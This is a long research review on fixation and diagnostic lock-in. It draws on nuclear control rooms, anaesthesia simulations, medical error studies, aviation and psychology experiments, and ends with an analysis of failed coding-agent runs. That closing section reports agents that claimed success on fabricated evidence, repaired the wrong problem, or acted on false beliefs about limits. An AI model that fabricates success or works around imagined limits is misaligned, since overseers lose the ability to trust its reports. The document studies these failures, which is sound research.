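*Cognitive Environment Simulation*, a 1987 report by Woods, Roth and Pople for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists fixation among the major forms of human error in nuclear plants, citing a study of operators that Woods published in 1984. It also explains how operators can keep a wrong diagnosis despite what their instruments show.

A low water level in a steam generator is normal just after a reactor shuts down, and a good operator ignores it. An operator who believes that the pipe feeding the generator has broken also expects a low level. In other circumstances, the same reading would be alarming. An operator's current explanation therefore determines which readings surprise them, and a wrong explanation can make a sign of trouble look routine. The useful evidence may be something that fails to happen, such as a level that stays normal when the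 supposed break should have lowered it.

In another of their examples, water level and pressure in the reactor's cooling system are slowly falling while pumps push in replacement water at a very high rate. A leak from the system would explain all three readings. Then the level stops falling, with the normal outflow closed, but the flow of replacement water remains extremely high. If that water were reaching the system, the level should be rising. A break in the supply line, beyond the flow meter, now fits better. No single reading contradicts the first diagnosis, so to revise it the operator has to notice that the readings, taken together, no longer fit it.

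In one simulated accident, the experimenters cut the plant's outside power, which disabled the radiation indicator that would normally have revealed a broken steam generator tube, and then broke one of those tubes. The operator responsible for the reactor saw pressure and water level fall and puzzled over this for several minutes. He then asked the colleague who was watching the steam side, "do you see anything funny about the steam generators?" The colleague found clear evidence of the break, and the whole crew then understood what was happening.

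The colleague had been in the room throughout, and the answer had been on the panel. A question from someone whose attention was elsewhere helped. The case is a weak example of fixation, though, because the first operator seems to have had no explanation rather than a wrong one.

A 1987 review by Woods and others provides more general evidence from several studies of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies. According to *Behind Human Error*, the review's main finding was that when crews corrected a mistaken assessment, the correction came mostly from a member who brought a fresh point of view. The finding is plausible and has been influential, but it probably understates how often people correct themselves, because an operator who drops a wrong idea after a few seconds may never mention it, and observers would then miss the correction.

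A larger group does not always bring more points of view. During an emergency at the Ginna nuclear plant in New York, the staff of the technical support centre spent about 90 minutes on a single risky decision and missed other abnormal conditions that needed attention.

Some plants have tried to prevent hasty diagnoses by requiring operators to do nothing for five minutes after an automatic shutdown except watch and confirm that the automatic systems are responding properly. Woods and colleagues expected this rule to have a limited effect on thinking, because people find it hard to suppress an explanation that a signal has brought to mind. They proposed testing such rules on a computer program that imitates an operator's reasoning. The program could be set to get stuck on one explanation, or to behave like a "Hamlet" who considers possibilities for too long before acting. It could also start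 with a separate explanation for every symptom, which made it resistant to fixation but created extra work whenever one fault had caused all the symptoms.

Control-room studies usually have few participants, since licensed operators are scarce and each full-scale simulator session needs a whole crew. In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen (2018) re-analysed a study of five crews handling emergencies that their written procedures did not fully cover.

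### A blocked breathing tube

Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, put a larger group of 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees through one simulated emergency in a fully equipped operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, describe the task and the results.

Each doctor took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could have explained the fall, but each conflicted with some of the evidence. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. The blockage was less obvious because some air still got through, though too little to keep the patient alive. Treating any of the other conditions would bring no lasting improvement.

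The doctors thought aloud as they worked and later reviewed the video with Rudolph, who sorted their behaviour into four patterns. The figures in the last three columns are averages.

| Pattern | Doctors | Fixed the breathing problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
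| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Nine doctors diagnosed the blockage, and seven of them fixed the problem. The fixated doctors considered nearly four diagnoses each, but they kept returning to the same wrong one and repeating steps they had already taken. The most common way to fail, seen in 17 doctors, was what Rudolph calls vagabonding, in which a doctor jumps from one plausible diagnosis to the next without properly testing any of them. These doctors considered more diagnoses than the successful group did. Earlier research had generally recommended considering more possibilities to overcome fixation, but that advice would have been useless or harmful for them.

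The adaptive doctors followed up their diagnoses more thoroughly than the other groups did. Anaesthetists learn a sequence of steps for each likely problem that both treat the patient and test the diagnosis. For example, if something passes freely down the breathing tube, the tube is probably clear. The adaptive group took 3.6 different steps per diagnosis, compared with 2.0 in the fixated group and 1.5 among the vagabonds.

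The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Rudolph developed the four patterns after watching the sessions and distinguished the adaptive pattern partly by its success, so it is unsurprising that every success falls into that row. The doctors also faced only one scenario, in a simulator where they had reason to expect trouble. The study still shows that many trained people can fail on a problem their training covered, and that they fail in opposite ways. Rudolph attributes the failures to limits in reflection and communication, not to weak technical knowledge.

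### How acting on a diagnosis tests it and entrenches it

Morrison and colleagues then built a mathematical model to explain the four patterns. In it, a doctor has a leading diagnosis whose plausibility starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the doctor works through the steps for that diagnosis, each completed step produces evidence, which counts against the diagnosis if it is wrong. Meanwhile an alternative gains plausibility, and once it overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts a new set of steps.

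The model also contains a feedback loop in which the more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence, which makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still. Acting takes time, so at first there is little evidence to counter the diagnosis, and it seems increasingly plausible. Morrison and colleagues call this early stage the honeymoon period. By the time the results of the doctor's actions come in, the doctor may be too confident to take much notice of them.

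The simulated doctor had three wrong diagnoses to work through before the correct one. When confidence strongly reduced the weight of evidence, the doctor never left the first diagnosis. When the effect was weak, the doctor quickly rejected the three wrong diagnoses but then rejected the correct one too, because an alternative overtook it before enough supporting evidence had arrived. At a strength in between, the doctor held each diagnosis just long enough to test it and stopped at the right one. In eleven runs with the weak effect, the time needed for a step ranged from 1 to 16 minutes, and the faster doctors kept the correct diagnosis while the slower ones dropped it.

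*The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009), the published version of this work, concludes that some confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is useful. This is a reasonable reading of the model, but the model is more an argument than a test, because its makers designed it to reproduce the four patterns. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would also produce these patterns. A doctor who is merely slow to think of alternatives would also look fixated.

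The model assumes that acting on a wrong diagnosis always produces evidence against it, so a doctor who keeps working through the steps has a chance of discovering the error. This may not hold for an agent with a false limit belief, because the agent avoids the action that would test the belief. In that case, taking more steps, or faster ones, does little to correct it.

### Diagnoses that doctors settled too soon

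Simulations show how people fail in staged emergencies, but to study failures in ordinary practice, researchers mostly rely on cases that went wrong. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths.

Nobody was at fault in seven of the 100 cases. In the other 93, the reviewers identified 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. System problems, such as inefficient procedures or poor communication, contributed to 65 percent of the cases, and thinking errors to 74 percent. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

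This is good evidence that premature closure is common among serious errors. It doesn't show that closing early is usually a mistake, because the study included no cases in which a doctor settled on a diagnosis early and was right. Suppose doctors settle early on a diagnosis for 900 patients out of 1,000 and are wrong about 90 of them. They keep an open mind about the other 100, who are harder to diagnose, and are wrong about 20. Early closure would then precede 82 percent of the errors, even though doctors were wrong half as often when they closed early.

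That example's total of 110 errors in 1,000 patients is realistic. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, typical estimates of diagnostic error are 10 to 15 percent, though neither autopsy studies nor malpractice claims give a complete count.

Hindsight also biases case reviews. The reviewer already knows the correct diagnosis, so the cues that pointed to it stand out, and an alternative that seemed remote at the time looks like one that any careful doctor would have considered. Premature closure is especially open to this bias because its definition depends on which alternatives were reasonable. De Keyser and Woods proposed a fairer standard based on what comparable practitioners would have thought or done in the same situation. The results from the 39 trainees come close to providing that standard for the blocked tube. Thirty of them missed it, so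 a hospital would have weak grounds for blaming a single trainee who made the same mistake.

### Pilots who carry on

In aviation, a plan continuation error occurs when a crew continues with a plan, often a landing, after a change in conditions has made it a bad one. Some crews continue because they missed the change and are acting on a false belief. Others know that the weather has worsened but judge that they can still land. These crews may have true beliefs but poor judgement. Because the flight path would look the same in either case, accident investigators can establish that a crew continued far more easily than why it did.

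Pilots also make mode errors, which by definition involve a false belief. The crew thinks the aircraft's automatic systems are in one mode when they are in another. Such an error seems to have contributed to an airliner crash near Strasbourg in 1992. Afterwards, several people in the industry recalled earlier flights on which crews had made similar errors without harm. On at least one of those flights, the aircraft began an unexpected, rapid descent. A ground-proximity alarm alerted the crew, who broke off the landing and climbed away.

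Accident files leave out flights like that one. In 1985 the engineer Jens Rasmussen made the general point that reported frequencies of human error include only the errors that nobody caught in time. The files can show that plan continuation and mode errors sometimes kill people, but not how often crews make these errors or what share they correct.

Flight simulator studies avoid selection bias because researchers see every crew that faces the scenario, including those that do well. In 1993 Ute Fischer, Judith Orasanu and a colleague watched crews deal with several connected problems in a simulated flight. Every crew had a written procedure for each problem. The better crews kept track of how the problems affected one another. The weaker ones simplified the situation, reacted to immediate demands and did not prepare for what would come next, and they often solved one problem in a way that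 made another worse.

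## Experiments on breaking fixation in people

Psychologists have tried to break fixation by making people more alert, pointing something out to them, giving them a break, making them argue against themselves, or bringing in someone else. Dozens of experiments have tested breaks, while some other remedies each rest on a single study by their inventor. Most of the tests use puzzles in which people overlook a better method, and a remedy for that may not help someone who has considered the direct approach and wrongly ruled it out.

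### Warnings

Luchins told some participants "Don't be blind" during the water jar experiment. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of them then found the short method. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) describes the same result as a fall of about 55 percent in the fixation effect. The two accounts are compatible, because if 77 percent of solutions would otherwise have used the long method, a 55 percent fall would leave about 35 percent using it.

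Those three words had a large effect, but they may have done more than encourage people to concentrate. Someone who hears "Don't be blind" partway through a series of identical problems can guess that the next one is different. Shulman reports that the Luchinses later gave people real jars and real fluid, with little success, and blamed participants' existing attitudes to arithmetic.

Studies disagree on whether warning people against copying an example stops them from doing it. David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991) showed some engineers a flawed example before asking them for a design of their own. The engineers tended to copy the flaws, and telling them to avoid those features did not help. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg (2005) gave a similar instruction to people who were not designers, and it eliminated the copying. Neroni and Crilly cite further studies on both sides. In one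 that found no benefit, Smith and two colleagues (1993) told people that examples restrict creativity and that they should try not to let this happen. These people copied as much as those who had no warning.

The eye movements that Bilalić and colleagues recorded in chess players suggest that warnings fail because fixated players who are told to look for alternatives think they are already doing so.

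Neroni and Crilly suspected a different reason, that people accept fixation is common but assume it happens to others. They tested this online with university students. Students in one group solved jar problems, found out whether they had missed the short method on the last one, and then read an explanation of fixation. A second group read a lecture about the same experiment and had to pass a quiz on it. A control group did arithmetic with the jar formula and read nothing about fixation.

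All three groups then did a new task, finding a path of words through a grid of letters. The first six grids had only a long solution. The seventh also had a shorter one, and in the eighth only the shorter one worked.

| Group | People | Kept to the long path on the seventh grid | Solved the eighth grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw their own result | 36 | 72% | 33% |
| Read the lecture | 35 | 94% | 26% |
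| Heard nothing about fixation | 38 | 92% | 18% |

The lecture made no difference on the seventh grid, even though everyone in that group had just shown they understood the lecture. Seeing their own result helped people, but 26 of the 36 still missed the shorter path a few minutes later. The differences on the eighth grid could easily be due to chance. That grid matters more for this report because people who fail it may conclude that it has no solution, as many of Luchins's participants did.

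The gain on the seventh grid is also less certain because Neroni and Crilly excluded 59 of their original 168 participants for not completing the activities properly. The group that did best had just worked through another series with a shortcut at the end, so some of its members may simply have learned what such experiments are like.

### Cues and new descriptions

Unlike a warning that people may be missing something, a cue points them towards it. The classic experiment on cues is Norman Maier's two-string problem, published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. According to PsyBlog's *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso* (2007), most people quickly thought of lengthening a cord or using a pole. Maier kept asking for another way until they ran out of ideas.

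The solution Maier wanted was to tie a weight, such as a pair of pliers, to one cord and set it swinging like a pendulum. About 39 percent of his 61 participants thought of it without help. When people were stuck, he brushed against one of the cords as if by accident, so that it swayed. If this failed, he handed them the pliers and told them they needed nothing else. Another 38 percent solved the problem after these hints, and 23 percent never did.

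Maier did not compare the people who got the hint with a group that only had more time, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely. People who responded to the swaying cord usually did so within a minute, whereas in the ten minutes before any hint, about 5 percent of the remaining participants solved the problem each minute. Most of those who used the hint did not mention it when Maier asked how they had got the idea, so people's own accounts are a poor guide to what broke their fixation.

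A cue can also be a plain statement about what the task allows. Gabrielle Adams and colleagues tested such a cue in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2021. They gave 197 people a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single brick and asked them to make it strong enough to hold a heavier brick. Each brick they added would reduce their payment by ten cents. The best solution was to remove the supporting brick and let the roof sit on the layer below. Among people told only about the cost of adding bricks, 41 percent removed a brick, compared with 61 percent of those also told that removing bricks was free.

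This experiment is a randomized comparison with a reasonable sample, and its cue states a fact about the rules without giving the solution. Of these experiments, it is the closest to telling the agent in the sudo run that it was already root. But in the nine-dot problem, telling people that their lines could leave the square barely helped. Telling people the truth about a limit is enough only when they can do the rest of the task.

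Cues have an obvious practical drawback. The experimenter knows the answer, and a colleague trying to help usually doesn't. The psychologist Tony McCaffrey designed his generic-parts technique for people who have no such helper. It is a procedure for describing objects without mentioning what they are for:

1. Take an object and list its parts.
2. For each part, ask whether it can be broken down further. If so, break it down.
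3. Ask whether the name of the part implies a use. If so, replace the name with a description of its shape or material.
4. Repeat until no name implies a use.

MindBlog's *Innovation relies on the obscure* (2012) illustrates the difficulty with a problem in which someone must fasten two heavy steel rings together using a long candle, a match and a two-inch steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold them. The first step divides the candle into wax and a wick. "Wick" implies burning, so the third step replaces it with "string", which can tie the rings together. People who notice this have little trouble with the rest, such as scraping off the wax against the edge of the cube.

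McCaffrey tested the technique on eight problems. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*, people trained in the technique solved 67 percent more problems than untrained people. The trained group solved more than eight in ten, so the untrained group solved about half. The gain is large, but the evidence is a single study by the technique's inventor. Problems like the two rings also depend on one overlooked part of an object, which the technique is designed to find. It would probably help less with a mistaken belief about a rule or a procedure.

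### Breaks and new surroundings

Incubation is psychologists' term for the benefit of putting a problem aside and returning to it later. The popular explanation is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. In *Incubation effects*, Smith and Blankenship (1989) proposed a simpler explanation, that a wrong idea blocks the right one and people forget the wrong idea during a break.

Four experiments tested whether a break helps people solve problems by letting them forget misleading clues. The problems were rebuses, puzzles in which pictures and words stand for a phrase, and some came with misleading clues. People did better when they returned to a puzzle after a delay than when they worked on it without interruption, and the groups that gained most from the delay had also forgotten more of the clues. This fits the forgetting account but does not prove it, because a longer delay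 might improve performance and weaken memory for separate reasons.

Many experiments on incubation, or taking a break from a problem, have found no benefit, so pooled results are more useful than any single study. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 comparisons and found an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a benefit of 0.39 across 52 studies, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.53. With a benefit of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who had taken a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who had not about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if breaks had no effect.

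Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped most with tasks that require many different ideas, and less with verbal and visual puzzles that have one right answer. Diagnosing a fault is more like solving one of these puzzles. Breaks also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand.

The two analyses disagree about what people should do during a break. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding activities reduced the benefit of a break, and that for verbal puzzles an easy task was better than rest. Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference according to mental load, but they did find that breaks had a different effect when people had seen misleading cues than when they had seen helpful or irrelevant ones. This partly supports the idea that breaks work by helping people let go of a wrong idea.

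If forgetting is what helps, people should also benefit from leaving surroundings that remind them of the wrong idea. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, tested this in two experiments with 146 and 120 students. In each problem, students saw three words and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For *luck*, *belly* and *pie*, the answer is *pot*. The students first memorized misleading partners for the words, such as *fortune*, *fat* and *chart*, shown over a photograph of a place. They then had five seconds to solve the problem with the same photograph behind it. Later they tried again, with either that photograph or a new one.

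Students solved more of the problems they had first failed when the second attempt came two or three minutes later than when it came almost immediately. After the delay, a new photograph helped slightly more than the old one, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each experiment. On an immediate second attempt, the new photograph had no clear effect. The evidence that new surroundings help only after a delay is weaker, because neither experiment alone showed a significant difference between the new photograph's effect after a delay and its effect on an immediate attempt. The difference was barely significant when Smith and Beda combined the data (*p* = 0.045).

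Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, tried similar ideas on working habits. They looked for Python programmers who used a roundabout method despite knowing the recommended one, such as adding up a list with a loop instead of Python's built-in function. Thirty-nine of them completed two sets of four tasks. Between the sets, the editor switched from a light colour scheme to a dark one or the reverse for one group. A second group had the same switch and was also told to forget the earlier tasks and solutions. A third group had neither the switch nor the instruction.

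Neither treatment got the programmers to change methods. On average, they rated the treatments 0.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, although 54 percent said they had rethought their solutions. With about 13 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The programmers also had little reason to change, because their usual code worked. Shulman raised the same objection to the jar problems. Still, earlier laboratory studies had found benefits from changing the background of a task and from telling people to forget a solution, and this experiment did not.

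People could not keep notes in any of these experiments. If breaks work through forgetting, a break should do little for someone who returns to a notebook with the wrong conclusion written on the first page.

### Arguing the other side

People can also break a fixation if something makes them examine the case against their own view. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) recruited students with firm opinions for or against the death penalty. Each student read two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students given no special instructions rated the study that supported their side as better and reported that their opinions had become stronger.

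Asking students to be as objective as a judge or juror did not remove this bias. The bias disappeared in another group that was told to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Both instructions had the same aim, but only the one that gave people a specific procedure worked.

Later research extended the idea to other judgements. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to German car experts, suggested a high or a low price and asked what it was worth. The suggested price influenced the experts less if they first had to give reasons against it. The exercise can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people how a past event might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten thoughts were more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable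 than those who had to list two, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as evidence that it was.

Doctors have a more elaborate version called structured reflection. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and any expected findings that are missing. The doctor then does the same for alternative diagnoses and ranks them. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2010) tested this on 36 trainee internists, who first reviewed cases of certain diseases. When new cases looked similar but had different causes, second-year trainees tended to give the diagnosis they had just seen. Reflecting on those cases afterwards improved their accuracy.

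Everyone reflected on cases they had already diagnosed once, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look and more time rather than from any particular procedure. Other attempts to train doctors out of fixation have failed. In a study of about 190 medical students, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught some of them to recognize certain biases and apply a strategy against them. The trained students made no fewer errors than the untrained ones.

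In a randomized experiment reported in 2020, Mamede and colleagues taught residents which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. This made the residents less likely to be misled by a recent case. The experiment used written cases, so it is unknown whether the training helps residents diagnose real patients. The result suggests that some apparent fixation is partly a lack of knowledge, and that knowing what to check may be more useful than knowing about bias.

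In a group, someone else can argue the opposing case, either a devil's advocate assigned to do so or a member who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that sincere dissenters prompted others to produce more original thoughts than assigned devil's advocates did. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers who made a business decision in small groups. Groups whose members agreed at the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency, but real disagreement reduced it more.

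These studies mostly measure the ideas and information that dissent produces, and a group can have more of both and still be wrong. A 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and others measured whether groups made the right choice. Each group had to choose the best of several job candidates from information that was divided among its members. Groups whose members disagreed at first chose correctly more often than groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite, even when none of those who disagreed had started with the right candidate.

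### Fresh reviewers

The studies of nuclear control rooms suggested that corrections tend to come from someone with a fresh point of view, but they could not separate the newcomer's effect from everything else happening at the time. Hoon-Seok Choi and Leigh Thompson (2005) separated that effect in the laboratory by having small groups think up ideas, then replacing one member in some groups. Those groups then produced more ideas, and more varied ones, than groups whose membership stayed the same.

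Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) gave groups a murder mystery to solve. Three members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed the case for a few minutes before a fourth person joined them. When the newcomer belonged to the same house, 29 percent of groups named the right suspect, compared with 60 percent when the newcomer came from a different house.

The outsiders' presence seems to have made the original members examine their disagreements more carefully. The improvement did not come from the outsiders having better ideas. Groups joined by an outsider were less confident in their answers despite being right more often. Every group in the comparison received a newcomer, so the experiment shows that an outsider is better than an insider, but not how either compares with adding no one.

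Adding people is different from replacing them. *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* notes that groups usually solve more problems and remember more than individuals, but argues that the better memory may become a handicap once a group is fixated, because the group has trouble forgetting a wrong idea that one member always remembers.

Newcomers can also acquire the fixation they are supposed to break. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked groups in a dark room how far a point of light was moving. The light was still, but in darkness it appears to drift. The first groups included the experimenters' collaborators, who gave greatly exaggerated answers. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the members one at a time. The exaggeration lasted for four or five rounds of replacements after the last collaborator had left, so people were passing on a false estimate they had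 learned as newcomers. However, these newcomers could not check the answer, and someone with access to the evidence might be harder to mislead.

Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) studied people who did have that access. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Each pair was actually one that the examiner had judged a match about five years earlier. The examiners were supposed to ignore the background information. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one still called them a match.

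Five people is a tiny sample, and examiners might sometimes change their minds without any misleading story. Research on diagnosis supports the same conclusion, though. In experiments in 2001 and 2002, Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues gave medical students and residents photographs of patients together with a suggested diagnosis. A wrong suggestion made them less accurate and changed which signs they reported seeing. A direct test would be to send two reviewers to the same stuck team and brief only one on the team's theory. None of these experiments did that, but together they are a good reason to let reviewers see the evidence before they hear the theory.

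### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they work, not by how much they help. Breaks come first because of the number of experiments on them, although their benefit is modest. Someone who knows the missing fact should state it before suggesting a break.

| Rank | Remedy | Measured benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break | 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in two pooled analyses | Mostly short puzzles |
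| 2 | Specific cue | 41% to 61% choosing the better solution in the Lego experiment | Someone must know what to point out |
| 3 | Considering the opposite | Removed bias in the original study and reduced it in a later one | Tests of judgement, seldom of problem solving |
| 4 | Sincere dissent | More balanced search for information than with a devil's advocate | Few tests with a right answer |
| 5 | Fresh reviewer | 60% of groups correct with an outsider, 29% with an insider | Few experiments, and a briefing can pass on the error |
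| 6 | Generic-parts technique | From about half of problems solved to more than eight in ten | One study, by its inventor |
| 7 | Structured reflection | Better accuracy on misleading cases | No control for a second look; related training failed |
| 8 | Seeing one's own fixation | 92% to 72% missing the shortcut | One study, with many exclusions |
| 9 | General warning | From a large benefit to none | Contradictory results |
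| 10 | New colour scheme, with or without an instruction to forget | None found among programmers | Only 39 participants |

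## How often it happens in annotated agent runs

Experiments on human fixation use problems that researchers chose because they mislead people, and accident files leave out mistakes that someone caught in time, so neither shows how often people get stuck in ordinary work. Lock-in is easier to count in agents because every run leaves a log, whether it passes or fails, and a reader can search the log for the step where the agent adopted a false premise. The closest thing to such a count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who published the sudo run.

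### The runs and the annotators

Zhao and colleagues combined seven models with three scaffolds to make 21 systems. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Devstral 2 and Kimi K2 Instruct. The scaffolds were MiniSWE; OpenHands, which offers a wider set of tools; and Terminus2, Terminal-Bench's reference agent. About 71 percent of the runs came from earlier public releases, and they produced the rest themselves.

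With 21 systems and 240 tasks, there were 5,040 possible runs, but 1,197 of these crashed or never finished. To compare the systems on the same tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept 89 of them, which left 1,794 valid runs. Of these runs, 610 passed and 1,184 failed. Pass rates ranged from 19 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE to 45 percent for GPT-5 in OpenHands.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and listed its evidence. Two people then independently read every failed run in full, checked the evidence and decided on the labels, settling disagreements by discussion. Their agreement on causes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the timing of errors, weighted kappa was at least 0.94.

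These are high figures for such a subjective task, but both annotators worked from the same draft. Medical students and residents in LeBlanc's experiments saw different signs in a photograph after someone suggested a diagnosis, and a draft label could influence annotators in the same way. Some of the agreement may come from both annotators following Claude's draft. Having a third person label a sample of runs without the draft would show how much.

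### Early errors and late signs

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, the lock-in step and the first visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one. The median decisive error came at about step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had therefore gone wrong by about step 7, long before there was a visible sign in most of them.

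Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the lock-in step was one step, so rescue was harder than the five-step difference between the first two medians suggests. There was no gap in 39 percent of runs, and the gap was longer than ten steps in 239 runs, about a fifth.

The run in which GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory shows how long an error can stay hidden. The site was supposed to go into a repository, a directory whose history the program git tracks. At step 2 the agent ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it, but the command printed nothing and left the agent in `/app`, where it had started. Probably the search found no repository and the next part of the command turned that empty result into a dot, which stands for the current directory, so the move succeeded without changing the agent's location.

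The agent took the lack of output as a sign of success. In the sudo run, `mkdir` had also printed nothing, and the agent concluded that the command had failed. At step 6, which the annotators marked as the lock-in step, GPT-5 tried to set up a branch, a separate line of versions in git, and began laying out the site. It then wrote pages for 16 steps without an error, because writing a file works equally well in any directory. At step 23, 21 steps after the decisive error, it tried to add the files to git and learned that it was not in a repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current directory, would have revealed the mistake at step 3.

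The published log shows no output for the git commands at step 6, although git normally reports an error when run outside a repository. If the scaffold lost that message, the agent was less careless than it looks.

In a larger set of runs, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that coding agents succeed more often when they gather context before editing, and that this difference in approach is visible within the first ten steps. This is a correlation, so it does not show that making a hasty agent read first would improve its results.

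### Nine causes

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error one of nine causes, which they sorted into three groups. In the first group, which they call epistemic, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

| Group | Cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
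| Epistemic | Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Output misreading | Misinterpreted output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Ignored signal | Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | Acted before basic verification | 3.7% |
| Competence | Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0% |
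| Competence | Capability limitation | Chose a sound strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | Met a real external obstacle | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | Fitted none of the above | 0.6% |

Epistemic errors accounted for 58 percent of failures and were the largest group in every system. Their share ranged from 44 percent for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. Zhao and colleagues do not break down false premises by system, so their figures can't show whether some models are more prone to false premises than others.

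Real obstacles caused fewer than one failure in ten. Agents also meet real obstacles in runs that succeed or that fail for other reasons, so this figure doesn't show that an agent is usually wrong when it believes it is blocked.

### What agents do after the lock-in step

Few of the agents stopped once a run was lost. The annotators recorded what each agent mostly did in the steps that remained.

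| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps. These agents detected an error but misdiagnosed it, and each repair was plausible given the misdiagnosis. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a similar case from a simulation of atoms. An agent mistook a directory for a file. When the simulation reported lost atoms, the agent attributed this to the heating rate, and it revised none of its six hypotheses across three errors.

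Agents that repeated the same approach resemble the operators whose pattern De Keyser and Woods called "this and nothing else". The table lists only the main behaviour, so it understates how common fabrication was. Fabrication occurred at some point in 26 percent of failed runs, and 84 percent of it began at or after the lock-in step.

In 71 percent of the runs that passed, the agent also made at least one error and recovered from it. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for recovery attempts that failed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. A long repair is probably a useful warning sign, but failed attempts may be long simply because nothing ends them, and stopping one sooner does not correct the diagnosis.

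Error signals, such as error messages and failing tests, appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent). Among runs with these signals, the agent responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed runs.

This gap probably exaggerates the difference in how attentive the agents were. An agent in a successful run has the whole run to respond, because the run never reaches a lock-in step. In a failed run, the agent has only until the lock-in step, and the first visible sign typically comes after it. Some of the 63 percent that did not respond may have had nothing to respond to yet. A fairer test would compare responses to the same kind of signal at the same step.

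### From 363 runs to a rate

False premises of some kind caused 30.7 percent of the 1,184 failures, or about 363 runs. That is about 20 percent of the 1,794 valid runs.

These figures don't show how often agents falsely believe they face a limit and then work around it. The 363 runs include every sort of unverified assumption, such as GPT-5's belief that it had changed directory, and agents that acted on a false premise only once. But the count probably misses some lock-ins that have a different label, as the sudo run easily could have. Adding runs labeled as output misreading, ignored signal or premature action raises the total to about 508, or 28 percent of valid runs.

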